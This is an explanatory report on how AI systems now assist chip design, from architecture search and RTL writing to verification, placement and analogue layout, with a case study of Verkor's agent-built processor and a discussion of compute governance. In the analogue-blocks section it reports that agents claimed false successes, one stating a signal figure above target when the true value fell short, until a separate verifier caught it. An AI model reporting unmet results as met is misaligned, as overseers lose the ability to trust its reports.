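# AI-automated chip design: its effect on the pace of specialised AI accelerators and on compute governance

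## How an AI accelerator is made, and why governments regulate chips

AI-automated chip design is the use of AI systems to do part of the engineering work that turns an idea for a chip into a layout a factory can manufacture. Engineers have relied on electronic design automation (EDA) software for that work since the 1980s, and AI systems now do some of what engineers used to do with it. Some of the chips designed this way are the ones AI runs on, so a change in how fast or how cheaply firms can design them matters for the pace of AI. It also matters for policy, because governments have begun to regulate AI by regulating those chips.

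An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models much faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators on the open market. Google and Amazon have their own, mainly for use in their own data centres. These are custom chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which are designed for one use or one customer. Most firms that design advanced chips send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

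### From a plan to a finished layout

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a convenient example because OpenAI and outside analysts have published dates for most of its history so far. It is an accelerator for inference, the running of trained models to answer users. According to the company's June announcement of the chip (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom implemented it in silicon, and Celestica provides the boards and racks. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes thirteen stages in making a chip, from first plan to volume production, many of which overlap.

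The firm first decides what the chip is for, how fast it should run, how much power and silicon it may use, and when it has to reach the market. Architects then draw a block diagram. They decide how many arithmetic units to include, how much memory to put near them and how wide to make the connections, and they simulate many variants before choosing one. The result is a specification with an area budget for each block. The firm also has to talk to suppliers at this stage to secure wafers, memory and packaging. For Jalapeño, OpenAI's own engineers designed the architecture around how the company's models use memory and networks.

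Designers then write the chip's behaviour as register-transfer-level code, or RTL, usually in the language SystemVerilog. RTL specifies where data move on each tick of the chip's clock and what happens to them along the way. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in most modern designs is custom, and the rest consists of licensed blocks, such as processor cores from Arm or memory controllers from Synopsys.

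Verification is the search for mistakes in that code while they are still cheap to fix. Verification engineers, who usually outnumber every other group in a design house, simulate the design under millions of random but valid inputs and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. For critical properties they also use formal tools, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. These tools run out of capacity on blocks that do arithmetic on wide streams of data, which limits their use on accelerators because accelerators consist largely of such blocks. The team covers about nine-tenths of the test cases quickly, but the rest can take weeks of specially written tests. The team freezes the RTL when it has met its coverage targets and has no serious bugs open. Before then, programmers start writing drivers and firmware on emulators, which are arrays of reprogrammable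 chips that run the design at about 50 MHz, roughly a thousand times faster than simulation on an ordinary processor.

Physical design turns the code into a chip layout. A synthesis program first translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists logic gates and the connections between them, with each gate taken from a library specific to the foundry's process. Placement assigns millions of these gates positions on the die (the piece of silicon that becomes the chip), and routing connects them with wires, on as many as 19 layers of metal in a high-performance AI processor. If a signal would arrive late, engineers resize or move gates, and sometimes they have to change the RTL. They then check the layout against the foundry's rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. The result is one very large file of shapes, and sending it to the foundry is called tape-out. Broadcom did the physical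 design for Jalapeño. Almost everyone who does this work uses tools from the same three suppliers: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.

Designers move back and forth between these stages, so a separate duration for each would mean little, and firms tend to quote a single time to tape-out. OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both periods end at tape-out, so OpenAI's must start around February 2025, more than half a year after the first hiring.

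### From tape-out to volume production

The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip, and runs silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give the factory time as three to four months, but they also give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon, which is not quite consistent. Customers can pay for priority lots, which save several weeks. The trade association ECIA gives a wider range, from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on how complex the process and later assembly are.

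The research group Epoch AI estimates that testing a finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight more. AI models move large amounts of data, so during packaging manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring connects the two. Epoch AI identifies TSMC's version of this packaging, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), as the first major bottleneck in the supply of AI chips, in late 2024 and early 2025. The market researcher TrendForce (2024) put the lead time for HBM at more than two quarters from the start of the wafer to final packaging, so a buyer who orders memory only at tape-out may end up with finished logic dies and no memory to package with them.

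Engineers then test whether the chip works, a stage called bring-up. They mount the first packaged samples on test boards, try to boot them, look for faults and work around what they can in firmware. By August 2026, nine months after Jalapeño's tape-out, OpenAI had had physical chips for three months, according to Shan and colleagues. The first samples must therefore have taken about six months to reach the laboratory, which is roughly how long fabrication and packaging take together.

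The first version of a chip, called the A0 stepping, rarely goes on sale. If it has faults that firmware cannot work around, the designers make a revised version, called a respin, which must also be manufactured. A small respin (A0 to A1) typically changes only the metal wiring. For a large one (A0 to B0), the team repeats design, verification and layout, and usually needs a complete new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. Jalapeño's B0 was already in the factory in August, with about 25 percent better performance per watt than A0.

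Volume production comes last, along with further work on yield, the share of dies that are usable. In its announcement, OpenAI aimed for a first deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect output to grow gradually over 2027, with most of it coming at the end of that year. On that schedule, most of the chips will arrive about two years after tape-out, compared with the 16 months the design took.

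### The usual figures for time and cost

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. They call this widely understood but cite no source. They also work for Verkor, which builds an AI agent for designing chips and would benefit from a high estimate of today's design costs, though the figures are not outlandish.

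*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months as the typical time from RTL to bring-up at advanced nodes (a node is a generation of manufacturing process, labelled in nanometres). The article argues that new chips are within reach of many kinds of firm, so a short estimate suits its case, while a long one suits Verkor's. The 18 months also exclude the architecture work at the start and the increase to volume production at the end, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

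The cost of designing a chip is less clear. A firm pays it once, to design the chip and prepare it for manufacture, however many copies it then makes. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *Architecture 2.0*, collects two public estimates. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that a design at the newest node cost about $30 million in 2006, at 65 nm, and more than $540 million in 2020, at 5 nm. The consultancy McKinsey estimates roughly $175 million at 10 nm, $300 million at 7 nm and $540 million at 5 nm, including validation and the qualification of licensed blocks. Janapa Reddi warns that what such accounts include varies from firm to firm and chip to chip.

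That warning may be too mild. In an older article, the research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed McKinsey's chart as wrong and reported that several start-ups it had worked with had made leading-edge chips on TSMC's 7 nm process for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out. That is at most a quarter of McKinsey's figure for the same node. Part of the gap presumably arises because a start-up's first chip is a different undertaking from a market leader's flagship. About $400 million is therefore a fair figure for a large and complicated design, but a poor guide to a newcomer's minimum cost.

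Verification takes up a large share of chip design. Krishna and colleagues say it is often estimated at over half of total spending, but don't say who made the estimates. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, puts it at roughly half of project time, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 percent of effort, depending on the design. These figures measure different things, so none strictly confirms another, but they all suggest that checking a design takes at least about as many resources as producing it.

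Checking increasingly fails to catch every error. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the share of projects that got a chip right on the first attempt fell from about 30 percent to 24 percent, and then to 14 percent in the 2024 edition of the same survey. In 2026 the share was 5 percent among respondents working on fixed-design chips, according to Siemens EDA. The organisers changed how they recruited participants between 2022 and 2024, which makes the longer decline less certain than the latest drop. Siemens EDA does not claim to know the cause, but points to chips that contain more processors, more software and more interactions between parts than older verification methods had to cover.

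### Why compute became a target of policy

In policy writing, compute means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. The inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them leaves no less for others. A government that wants to keep a published algorithm from somebody has no physical object to withhold. Chips are physical objects, and the paper bases its argument on four of their properties.

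Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of accelerators in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Hardware is also excludable, meaning a seller or a state can withhold chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count an owner's chips, look up their speed and estimate how much computation is available. Few firms can make the chips or the machines that make them, so a rule that binds a handful of companies covers most of the world's supply.

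The fourth property has held up well since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90 percent of fabrication at advanced nodes. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. AI chipmakers therefore had room to take a larger share of logic production, but that room has shrunk. In 2026 SemiAnalysis counted TSMC's capacity for 3 nm wafers among the biggest constraints on AI hardware.

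Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing AI through compute has limits. They list threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable. They also name developments that could erode the approach: small specialised models that are dangerous without much compute, buyers who smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, and progress in algorithms and hardware. Chip design contributes to hardware progress. If a new accelerator does twice the work of an old one, a limit on the number of chips permits twice the computation. For reasons like this, they recommend that governments periodically review which technologies they control.

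Governments can regulate chips in three ways. They can limit which chips firms may sell and to whom, as the United States does with export thresholds based on performance. They can control access to the EDA software used to design chips, the lithography machines that print circuits, and the foundries that manufacture chips. According to *Defying Moore*, recent rules keep China from technology at 7 nm and below. Governments can also track chips in use. Sastry and colleagues discuss creating an international registry of AI chips for this purpose and requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much compute they use for training.

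AI-automated design affects these policies only if three things happen. First, AI has to cut the time or cost of design by enough to matter next to the months of manufacturing and the respins. Second, firms have to use the savings to make more or better chips, rather than keep the money and ship what they would have shipped anyway. Third, the new chips have to differ in a way that matters to a rule. For instance, a design might do useful work while staying under an export threshold, or make up for an older manufacturing process, or there might be so many different models that officials struggle to compare one stock of chips with another. These changes could weaken controls, but if faster design mostly helps the firms that already have access to the best factories, a country without that access falls further behind.

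## Which steps of chip design AI now does

Conventional EDA software automated much of chip design before machine learning arrived, and Igor Markov, a researcher in the field, argues in the Tom's Hardware article *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that "EDA has always been a type of AI". Two newer methods extend that automation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many designs, gets a score for each and learns which choices raise the score. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) writes code and scripts, runs the ordinary EDA tools, reads their reports and revises its work. Both methods need a computer to judge whether one design is better than another. It can do this quickly and exactly for a small circuit but only roughly for a whole accelerator, which explains much of AI's uneven progress across the steps of chip design.

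### Choosing the architecture

An AI agent can run the same simulation loop as a human architect. It proposes a set of parameters, reads the simulator's estimates of speed and area, and then proposes another set.

Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026), in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, tested whether an agent that is good at optimising chip designs knows anything about hardware or is just good at searching. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a simulated accelerator with 15 adjustable parameters, such as the number of cores and the size of the caches. The agent had to find the settings that ran nine matrix multiplications fastest without using more silicon area than Nvidia's A100. The parameters had their real names in half the conditions, while in the other half they were anonymous variables between 0 and 1 and the simulator's readings were unlabelled. The problem was otherwise the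 same, including the best design the agent could reach.

The agent found faster designs with fewer simulations when the variables were named. Its best design per run averaged 718.9 microseconds with names and 819.9 without, a reduction of 12.3 percent, and it used 58 simulations per run instead of 194. From its logs, the agent also appears to have done some reasoning about hardware. In one run it guessed that the caches were larger than necessary, shrank them to make room for more cores, saw one of the multiplications slow down, and dropped the guess. It did nothing comparable when the variables were anonymous.

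Sharan and colleagues then added a critic, a second copy of the model that comments on the search so far. They conclude that the critic recovers most of what the agent loses without names, but this holds only when comparing the best run in each condition. The critic closed about three-quarters of the gap between the best runs and less than two-fifths of the gap between the averages. Both fractions are uncertain because each condition had only five or six runs. The best design also beat a simulated H200, a newer Nvidia chip, by 5.4 percent. Sharan and colleagues caution against reading much into this result, since a chip tuned to nine multiplications should perform well on them.

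Agents can also invent logic instead of tuning parameters. ArchAgent, a system from Berkeley researchers, uses Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the LLM then builds on the best versions. Tom's Hardware reports that in two days ArchAgent produced a new rule for deciding which data a cache should discard. The rule beat the previous best by 5.3 percent in instructions per clock cycle on traces of Google's workloads. On older, heavily studied benchmarks, ArchAgent took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, says the work still took a lot of human guidance.

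### Writing the RTL

An LLM agent that writes RTL usually works in two loops (Zang, Song and colleagues, *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, 2025). In the fast loop, the agent runs the compiler and fixes syntax errors. In the slower loop, it simulates the circuit, compares the circuit's behaviour with the specification and looks for the cause of any difference.

AI does very well on short Verilog exercises. ChipAgents (2025), a start-up that sells AI agents for chip design, announced in January 2025 that its system had solved 152 of the 156 tasks in VerilogEval, Nvidia's test of small Verilog modules. Zang and colleagues warn that such tests are weak evidence about industrial work, where most of the difficulty is in connecting modules. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 44 realistic modules with complex internal hierarchies, and the strongest model they report, Claude 4.5 Opus,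 got 30.74 percent of the Verilog right.

That was in January, and models have improved since. *AIChipBench* (2026), from November, tests newer ones on RTL for AI accelerators. In twelve tasks an agent has to write a correct design, and in four others it has to make a correct design at least 5 percent faster with at most 2 percent more logic. The overall score multiplies the two success rates, so an agent that succeeds half the time at each kind of task gets only 25 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 score about 25. Newer models do not necessarily do better, as OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 score below 17. Even a score of 25 is far too low for a team to accept the code without checking it.

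An agent may design better chips if it writes less of the RTL itself. In high-level synthesis (HLS), the designer describes the computation in C++ and a compiler works out the circuit. In a UCLA study, *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), Ding, Zou and colleagues compared the two routes. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol the same specifications and up to five rounds of an hour each, then checked the designs against a hidden set of tests. The designs were for an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can rewire after manufacture. Designs written in C++ ran 2.31 times as fast as designs the same model wrote directly in RTL. When the agents also edited the compiler's RTL, the designs ran 2.62 times as fast.

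One task, a circuit that discards overlapping boxes around objects in an image, shows how parallelism produced the speed. In C++, Gemini used two short compiler instructions to specify 256-way parallelism, and the compiler generated 43,914 lines of Verilog. Working directly in Verilog, Gemini wrote 378 lines that handled 32 boxes at a time in one phase and 8 in the other. The C++ version needed 127,000 clock cycles, compared with 1.86 million for the direct Verilog version, but used more than twenty times as much logic. That is a good trade on an FPGA with room to spare, but it might not be on an accelerator, where area costs money.

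Ding and colleagues describe the 2.6-fold gain as a result across their suite of 11 tasks, but the average covers 13 task-model pairings from only eight tasks, and each experiment ran only once. It leaves out three pairings in which Gemini failed to produce a valid RTL design, so it may understate the benefit for weaker models. Across the six tasks on which both models succeeded in both RTL and C++, Gemini achieved 40 percent of GPT's speedup in RTL and 95 percent in C++. GPT, the stronger model, did better with direct RTL than with C++ on two small tasks. The compiler seems to hold design knowledge that the models lack or fail to use, so improving it would be an easy way to get better results from the same agent.

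### Verification and debugging

Verification takes up so much of a project that automating it would save more than automating any other step. Agents can already read a specification and write a testbench, the program that feeds inputs to a design and checks its outputs. They can also write formal properties for a prover to check and, when a test fails, trace the signals back to the lines of RTL that caused the failure.

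A testbench can be wrong too, and a wrong one may pass a faulty chip. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) reviews CorrectBench, a system that checks for such errors. An LLM writes several imperfect designs from the same specification, and CorrectBench runs the testbench on all of them. If most of the designs fail in the same scenario, the testbench is probably at fault, and the LLM revises it. CorrectBench produces a correct testbench in 70.13 percent of cases, against 52.18 percent for an earlier system without the self-check. ConfiBench, which combines several testbenches, reaches 72.22 percent.

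Those scores come from circuits far smaller than an accelerator. Xu and colleagues regard the hardest parts as unsolved, including the rare cases that no test has exercised. They also point out that a small misreading of the specification tends to surface much later, as a low-level symptom that is hard to trace. An agent that writes both the design and the tests may make the same misreading in both, in which case the tests would miss the error.

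Verification also appears to remain a bottleneck at Nvidia, a leading chip designer. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, calls verification the "really long pole" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Nvidia uses AI in verification but still emulates its designs to make sure that they work.

### Standard cells and arithmetic circuits

AI saves the most engineering time on standard cells, the gate layouts that synthesis draws on. Engineers have to redo the library of these cells for each new manufacturing process. According to Dally, porting Nvidia's library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight engineers about ten months. A reinforcement-learning system now does it overnight on a single GPU. (Tom's Hardware calls the system NB-Cell, probably a mishearing of NVCell.) Reinforcement learning suits this work because cells are small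 and a program can quickly check each layout against the factory's rules.

Dally also says that reinforcement learning produces "totally bizarre" circuits that are 20 or 30 percent better than human ones. The article mentions area, power and performance but doesn't link the percentage to any of them. Both results come from Nvidia itself, and the comparison of ten months with one night leaves out the time Nvidia spent building the tool. Even if the figure is accurate, a circuit that is 30 percent better doesn't make the whole chip 30 percent better, because the rest of the chip is unchanged.

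In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had rewritten some of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix-multiplication unit of the TPU, Google's own accelerator. The rewrite removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still computed correctly and adopted the change for a forthcoming TPU. DeepMind also disclosed that synthesis tools later in the design flow had independently made the same saving, so the change probably didn't improve the finished chip.

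### Placement and the AlphaChip dispute

Reinforcement learning first became famous in chip design for placement, the step where researchers have argued most about whether it works. The argument is about macros, the large ready-made blocks (mostly memories) that designers position before the millions of small gates around them.

Google's system, now called AlphaChip, treats the job as a game with one move per macro. The state is the netlist together with the positions of the macros already on the die. The action is the choice of a grid cell for the next macro. After the last one, a conventional algorithm spreads clusters of gates over the remaining space, and the system calculates a reward:

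R = −(W + 0.5 D + 0.5 C)

W measures the length of the wires, D how densely the layout is packed and C how congested the wiring will be. The weights come from the independent tests below. All three measures are quick estimates, because a layout's real speed and power are known only after full routing, which takes far too long to repeat for every attempt. The agent also gets no reward until it has placed every macro, so it learns little from each attempt, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes. To address this, Google pre-trains the agent on earlier layouts before adapting it to the new one.

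In a June 2021 *Nature* paper, Google's researchers claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key metrics. A 2022 study at Google found that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better when properly implemented. Annealing moves blocks at random, keeps the improvements and accepts some bad moves early on so that it doesn't get stuck. A team at the University of California, San Diego published similar results in 2023.

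Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power and perhaps stopped some training runs too early. They also objected that the tests used 45 nm and 12 nm processes, while Google's method targets processes below 10 nm, and that the work had not been peer-reviewed. The same year, they published an addendum in *Nature* and released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip.

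The San Diego team then repeated its experiments with these objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised to cover events up to November 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained model, doubled the recommended amount of training and restarted runs that failed to converge. They also added an open 7 nm process and converted the one 7 nm test case Google has published. They used fewer machines than Google to collect experience, but Google says this slows training without changing the result. Their AlphaChip runs beat Google's released reference scores on Google's test case, so they had probably trained the model properly.

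One study compared placement methods on three open designs in three processes, nine cases in all. Annealing scored best on AlphaChip's own cost function in six cases and AlphaChip in three, one of them without pre-training. A commercial placer from Cadence, which doesn't optimise that function, gave the shortest final wiring in nearly every case. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final metrics in five of the six cases with larger designs. On one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours (counting each GPU as ten CPUs), annealing about 900 and Cadence's placer fewer than three.

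AlphaChip's layouts did meet timing better than annealing's in six of the nine cases. Its wiring also grew less when Cheng and colleagues quadrupled the size of Google's test case. AlphaChip's wiring became 3.7 percent longer than four times its original length and annealing's 6.4 percent longer, though annealing's was still shorter than AlphaChip's.

Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip has produced layouts for three generations of TPU and calls them "superhuman". Critics can't test that, because Google has not fully released the data or code behind the original paper. AlphaChip may well have improved on what Google's engineers would otherwise have drawn, since a tool can be useful without being the best available. But the public evidence is mostly against Google's claim that reinforcement learning beats methods that need less computing power. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based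 Chip Placement Algorithms* tested more widely, running six AI placement methods on 20 circuits. It also found the finished layouts unsatisfactory, partly because the quick estimates that guide such methods often fail to predict final speed, power and area.

AI also helps with smaller tasks elsewhere in physical design. Markov describes engineers who now take a couple of hours, instead of a couple of days, to turn a written description of a chip's power wiring into a formal one. He is more hopeful about agents that supervise the layout tools and decide, for example, whether to stop a run that is going badly.

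### Analogue blocks

An accelerator is mostly digital, but it also needs some analogue circuits, such as the phase-locked loop (PLL) that generates its clock. For a long time only specialists designed these, because stray electrical effects between wires can ruin a circuit whose schematic looks correct.

In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026), general-purpose agents took several such blocks from written specification to finished layout. The agents wrote their own layout programs and ran the checks with free tools on an open 130 nm process. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent completed a PLL in 52.4 hours from a specification alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an analogue-to-digital converter in 18.9 hours without human intervention, though it worked from a cleaned-up earlier design and a layout guideline written by a human designer. With only the specification and the guideline, it missed the target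 even after four human hints and help from a stronger model.

In all three converter runs, signal quality dropped by 8 to 13 decibels once the simulation included the effects of the wires. Diagnosing and fixing this took 8 to 14 hours, which was much of the total time. The agents also reported false successes. One reported 66.99 decibels when the true figure was 57.67, below the target of 60, because its extraction method had mishandled the coupling between wires. A separate verifier caught the error. In another test, Gemini 4 Neon worked unsupervised and laid out a more precise converter in under half an hour, but it stopped after missing its own target.

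So far these blocks exist only in simulation, and the simulations leave out random differences between transistors. The 130 nm process is also decades behind those used to make accelerators. Still, an agent can now do in a day or two work that once required a specialist's full attention, provided somebody else checks the result.

### From single steps to products

Most research covers one step at a time. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey published in November 2026 (Shen, Huang and Dong), makes this point about the field as a whole and finds no evidence yet that LLMs can replace its specialists. Agents tend to score lower when they have to handle several steps together, because choices at one step limit what is possible at the next.

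*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks that run from specification to physical layout. Of 396 final submissions, 25.0 percent of the digital and 35.2 percent of the analogue ones met every requirement. Some agents lost a valid design while trying to improve it, and others found a fault but couldn't repair it. In October, ChipAgents and Nvidia released a still harder test. The best agent, which runs on Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, says the test is hard because it covers the complete design flow, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*. ChipAgents had announced a score of 97.4 percent on VerilogEval 21 months before the new test's release.

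The three big EDA suppliers describe their own agents much more confidently. In July 2026 Synopsys unveiled a "fully autonomous" verification agent and claimed that it delivers validated RTL up to 50 times faster. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) also reports that Cadence introduced AuraStack, an agent that extends its range from silicon to whole systems, and that Siemens added self-checking agents to its Fuse product. In September Synopsys announced Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents due for general release by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

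All of these speeds and labels come from the vendors, and the figure of "up to" 50 times is a best case. SemiWiki describes a Synopsys scale of autonomy that runs from L1, assistants that help engineers use the software, through L2, agents for single tasks, up to L5. Downing (2026) reviews all three ranges in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* and observes that the new agents all rely on older tools. Conventional simulators, layout programs and checkers still do the calculations, so a customer who buys an agent still needs them.

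DSO.ai, an older Synopsys product, searches for good settings for the layout tools, a job engineers used to do by trial and error. Synopsys says that customers have taken more than 100 production designs to tape-out with it, and reports productivity gains of more than threefold and power savings of up to 25 percent. The tape-outs show that firms find it useful, but the figures for the gains again come from the vendor.

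### What holds automation back

Good training data are scarce because chip firms keep their designs secret. Public hardware code is limited and fragmented, as Xu and colleagues note, and it seldom pairs a specification with a correct circuit. Large designers have their own archives. Nvidia trained two internal models, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, on its architecture documents and the RTL of every GPU it has designed, and junior engineers now ask them questions they would once have taken to senior colleagues. Secrecy also restricts which models a designer can use, since foundries don't allow their process data to leave the premises. Yoshioka tested two open-weight models on a university's own servers with a commercial 65 nm process. Kimi K3 passed five of six tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two, but neither could repair a circuit from a description of its symptoms.

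Slow simulation limits how many attempts an agent can make. In the UCLA study, neither model improved one compiler-generated matrix-multiplication design, which was much smaller than a real accelerator. Ding and colleagues note that a single simulation of it nearly used up the time limit.

Finally, specifications leave out what experienced engineers take for granted. Yoshioka's PLL agent first produced a layout of 1.50 square millimetres, then reduced it to 0.28 once it had an area limit. Markov expects anyone who asks an AI for the "best" chip without defining "best" to end up fixing one problem after another in the results.

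| Step | Degree of automation | Best evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Agents search among options; people set the goals and limits | Sharan and colleagues: designs 12.3% faster when the agent knows what the parameters mean | Slow or approximate simulation |
| RTL | High on small modules, partial on realistic ones | *AIChipBench*: best agents score about 25 of 100 | Scarce proprietary code |
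| Verification and debugging | Agents draft tests and trace faults; people decide when testing is complete | Xu and colleagues: 70–72% of generated testbenches correct, on small circuits | Incomplete specifications, slow simulation |
| Standard cells and arithmetic circuits | Nearly complete for cell libraries at Nvidia | Dally's account: 80 engineer-months of work done overnight | Few public data to confirm the gains |
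| Placement and routing | High, mostly through conventional software; the benefit of reinforcement learning is in dispute | Cheng and colleagues: annealing gets the lowest cost in 6 of 9 cases | Quick estimates that predict the final layout poorly |
| Analogue blocks | Whole blocks on an old process, with independent checking | Yoshioka: a PLL in 52.4 hours from a specification | Confidential process data, slow simulation after layout |

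## Complete chips designed by AI or with its help

Agents still fail most benchmark tasks that cover the whole design flow, but a few firms have used them to produce complete designs by choosing the task carefully and letting the agent run for days. Verkor's agent produced a small processor and later a block for running language models, and the start-up Architect Labs says its system generated an entire accelerator. Nobody has reported manufacturing any of these three designs. OpenAI's Jalapeño has been made in silicon, but AI assisted an experienced team in designing it, and it is hard to say how much difference the AI made.

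### A processor from a 219-word specification

In December 2025 Verkor asked its agent, Design Conductor, to design VerCore, a small processor for RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute. The specification is short but unusually precise. It requires a five-stage pipeline, which lets the processor work on up to five instructions at once. It also sets a target clock of 1.6 GHz, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the point in the cycle at which signals will arrive. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, open-source layout tools and Spike, a simulator that shows what a correct RISC-V processor does with any program.

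According to Krishna and colleagues, the agent first wrote a proposal that described each pipeline stage and listed when the pipeline has to wait. It then started subagents, copies of the model with narrower tasks, to review the proposal by tracing instructions through it cycle by cycle. The review of the multiplier covered seven situations, such as a multiplication next to a branch, and ended in approval with two major and three minor concerns. Next the agent wrote the modules, each with its own testbench, and moved on only when they passed. Finally it assembled the processor, ran test programs on it and compared its register contents and memory accesses with Spike's.

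In one test, the agent traced a bug to the way the processor handled jumps. A pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so when a program jumps elsewhere, the processor has to discard what it has just fetched. The instruction at address 2008 (in hexadecimal) jumped to 2020. Spike then recorded a write to register x2, but VerCore wrote to x5. The agent converted the simulator's signal trace into a table and used a short Python script to find the first write that differed. Working back through the pipeline, it saw that the processor had recognised the jump and had the right target, but had not discarded the instruction at address 200C, which went on to execute and wrote to x5. The agent could then repair the logic that empties the pipeline and rerun the tests.

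Once every program passed, the agent worked on making the design faster. It read the layout tools' timing reports, changed the RTL to shorten the slowest paths and laid the chip out again. It also took several variants all the way to layout to compare their speed. Some lost two clock cycles at each branch and others lost one, including the fastest.

After 12 hours, the agent had produced a layout that runs at 1.48 GHz in the tools' analysis, 7.5 percent short of the 1.6 GHz target. It scores 3,261 on the CoreMark benchmark, a score that Krishna and colleagues compare to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. They stopped the run after a certain number of tokens, so the agent might have got closer to the target with more time.

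No factory could make this chip as it stands, because its layout uses ASAP7, an academic kit that imitates a 7 nm process and doesn't belong to any foundry. VerCore is tiny, at about 0.003 square millimetres without its caches, which the task didn't include. Krishna and colleagues call it Linux-capable but don't report running Linux on it. The test programs they name are CoreMark and MD5, a checksum routine.

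Humans contributed mostly by writing the specification. When it didn't include a limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor because it had no target to measure the design against. The agent also made mistakes an engineer would not, such as sometimes reading Verilog as if it were ordinary software. It once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. It used timing reports to correct such errors, but this took extra time and tokens. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still need to guide systems like theirs.

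The model may also have reproduced parts of existing designs, since many people have published RISC-V processors and some of that code is probably in the training data. Verkor calls this objection "specious". In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu describes taking a similar five-stage core to 1.55 GHz with the same design kit, working alone with a consumer AI subscription on one workstation. A simple RISC-V pipeline therefore seems easy for current models to design, whether or not they rely on memorised code, and Verkor's software is not essential to the task.

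### An inference block from a research paper

A better test is a design that nobody has published. When a language model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, and Google's TurboQuant algorithm compresses it. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a new version of their agent designed hardware for TurboQuant, and that they knew of no such hardware at the time. The agent ran on models released in April 2026, and Verkor called the result VerTQ.

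The agent received the TurboQuant papers, an existing software implementation and about a page of instructions. The instructions specified the target FPGA, a 125 MHz clock rate, the number formats and the demonstration model, Qwen3-4B. They also suggested placing the block between the processor and the memory, and excluded error handling. The agent decided most of the rest. In about 80 hours, it worked out an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the simulated block to vLLM (a widely used program for serving language models) and produced a layout for the FPGA. The design has 5,129 floating-point units in a 240-cycle pipeline and shrinks the KV cache by a factor of 4.3.

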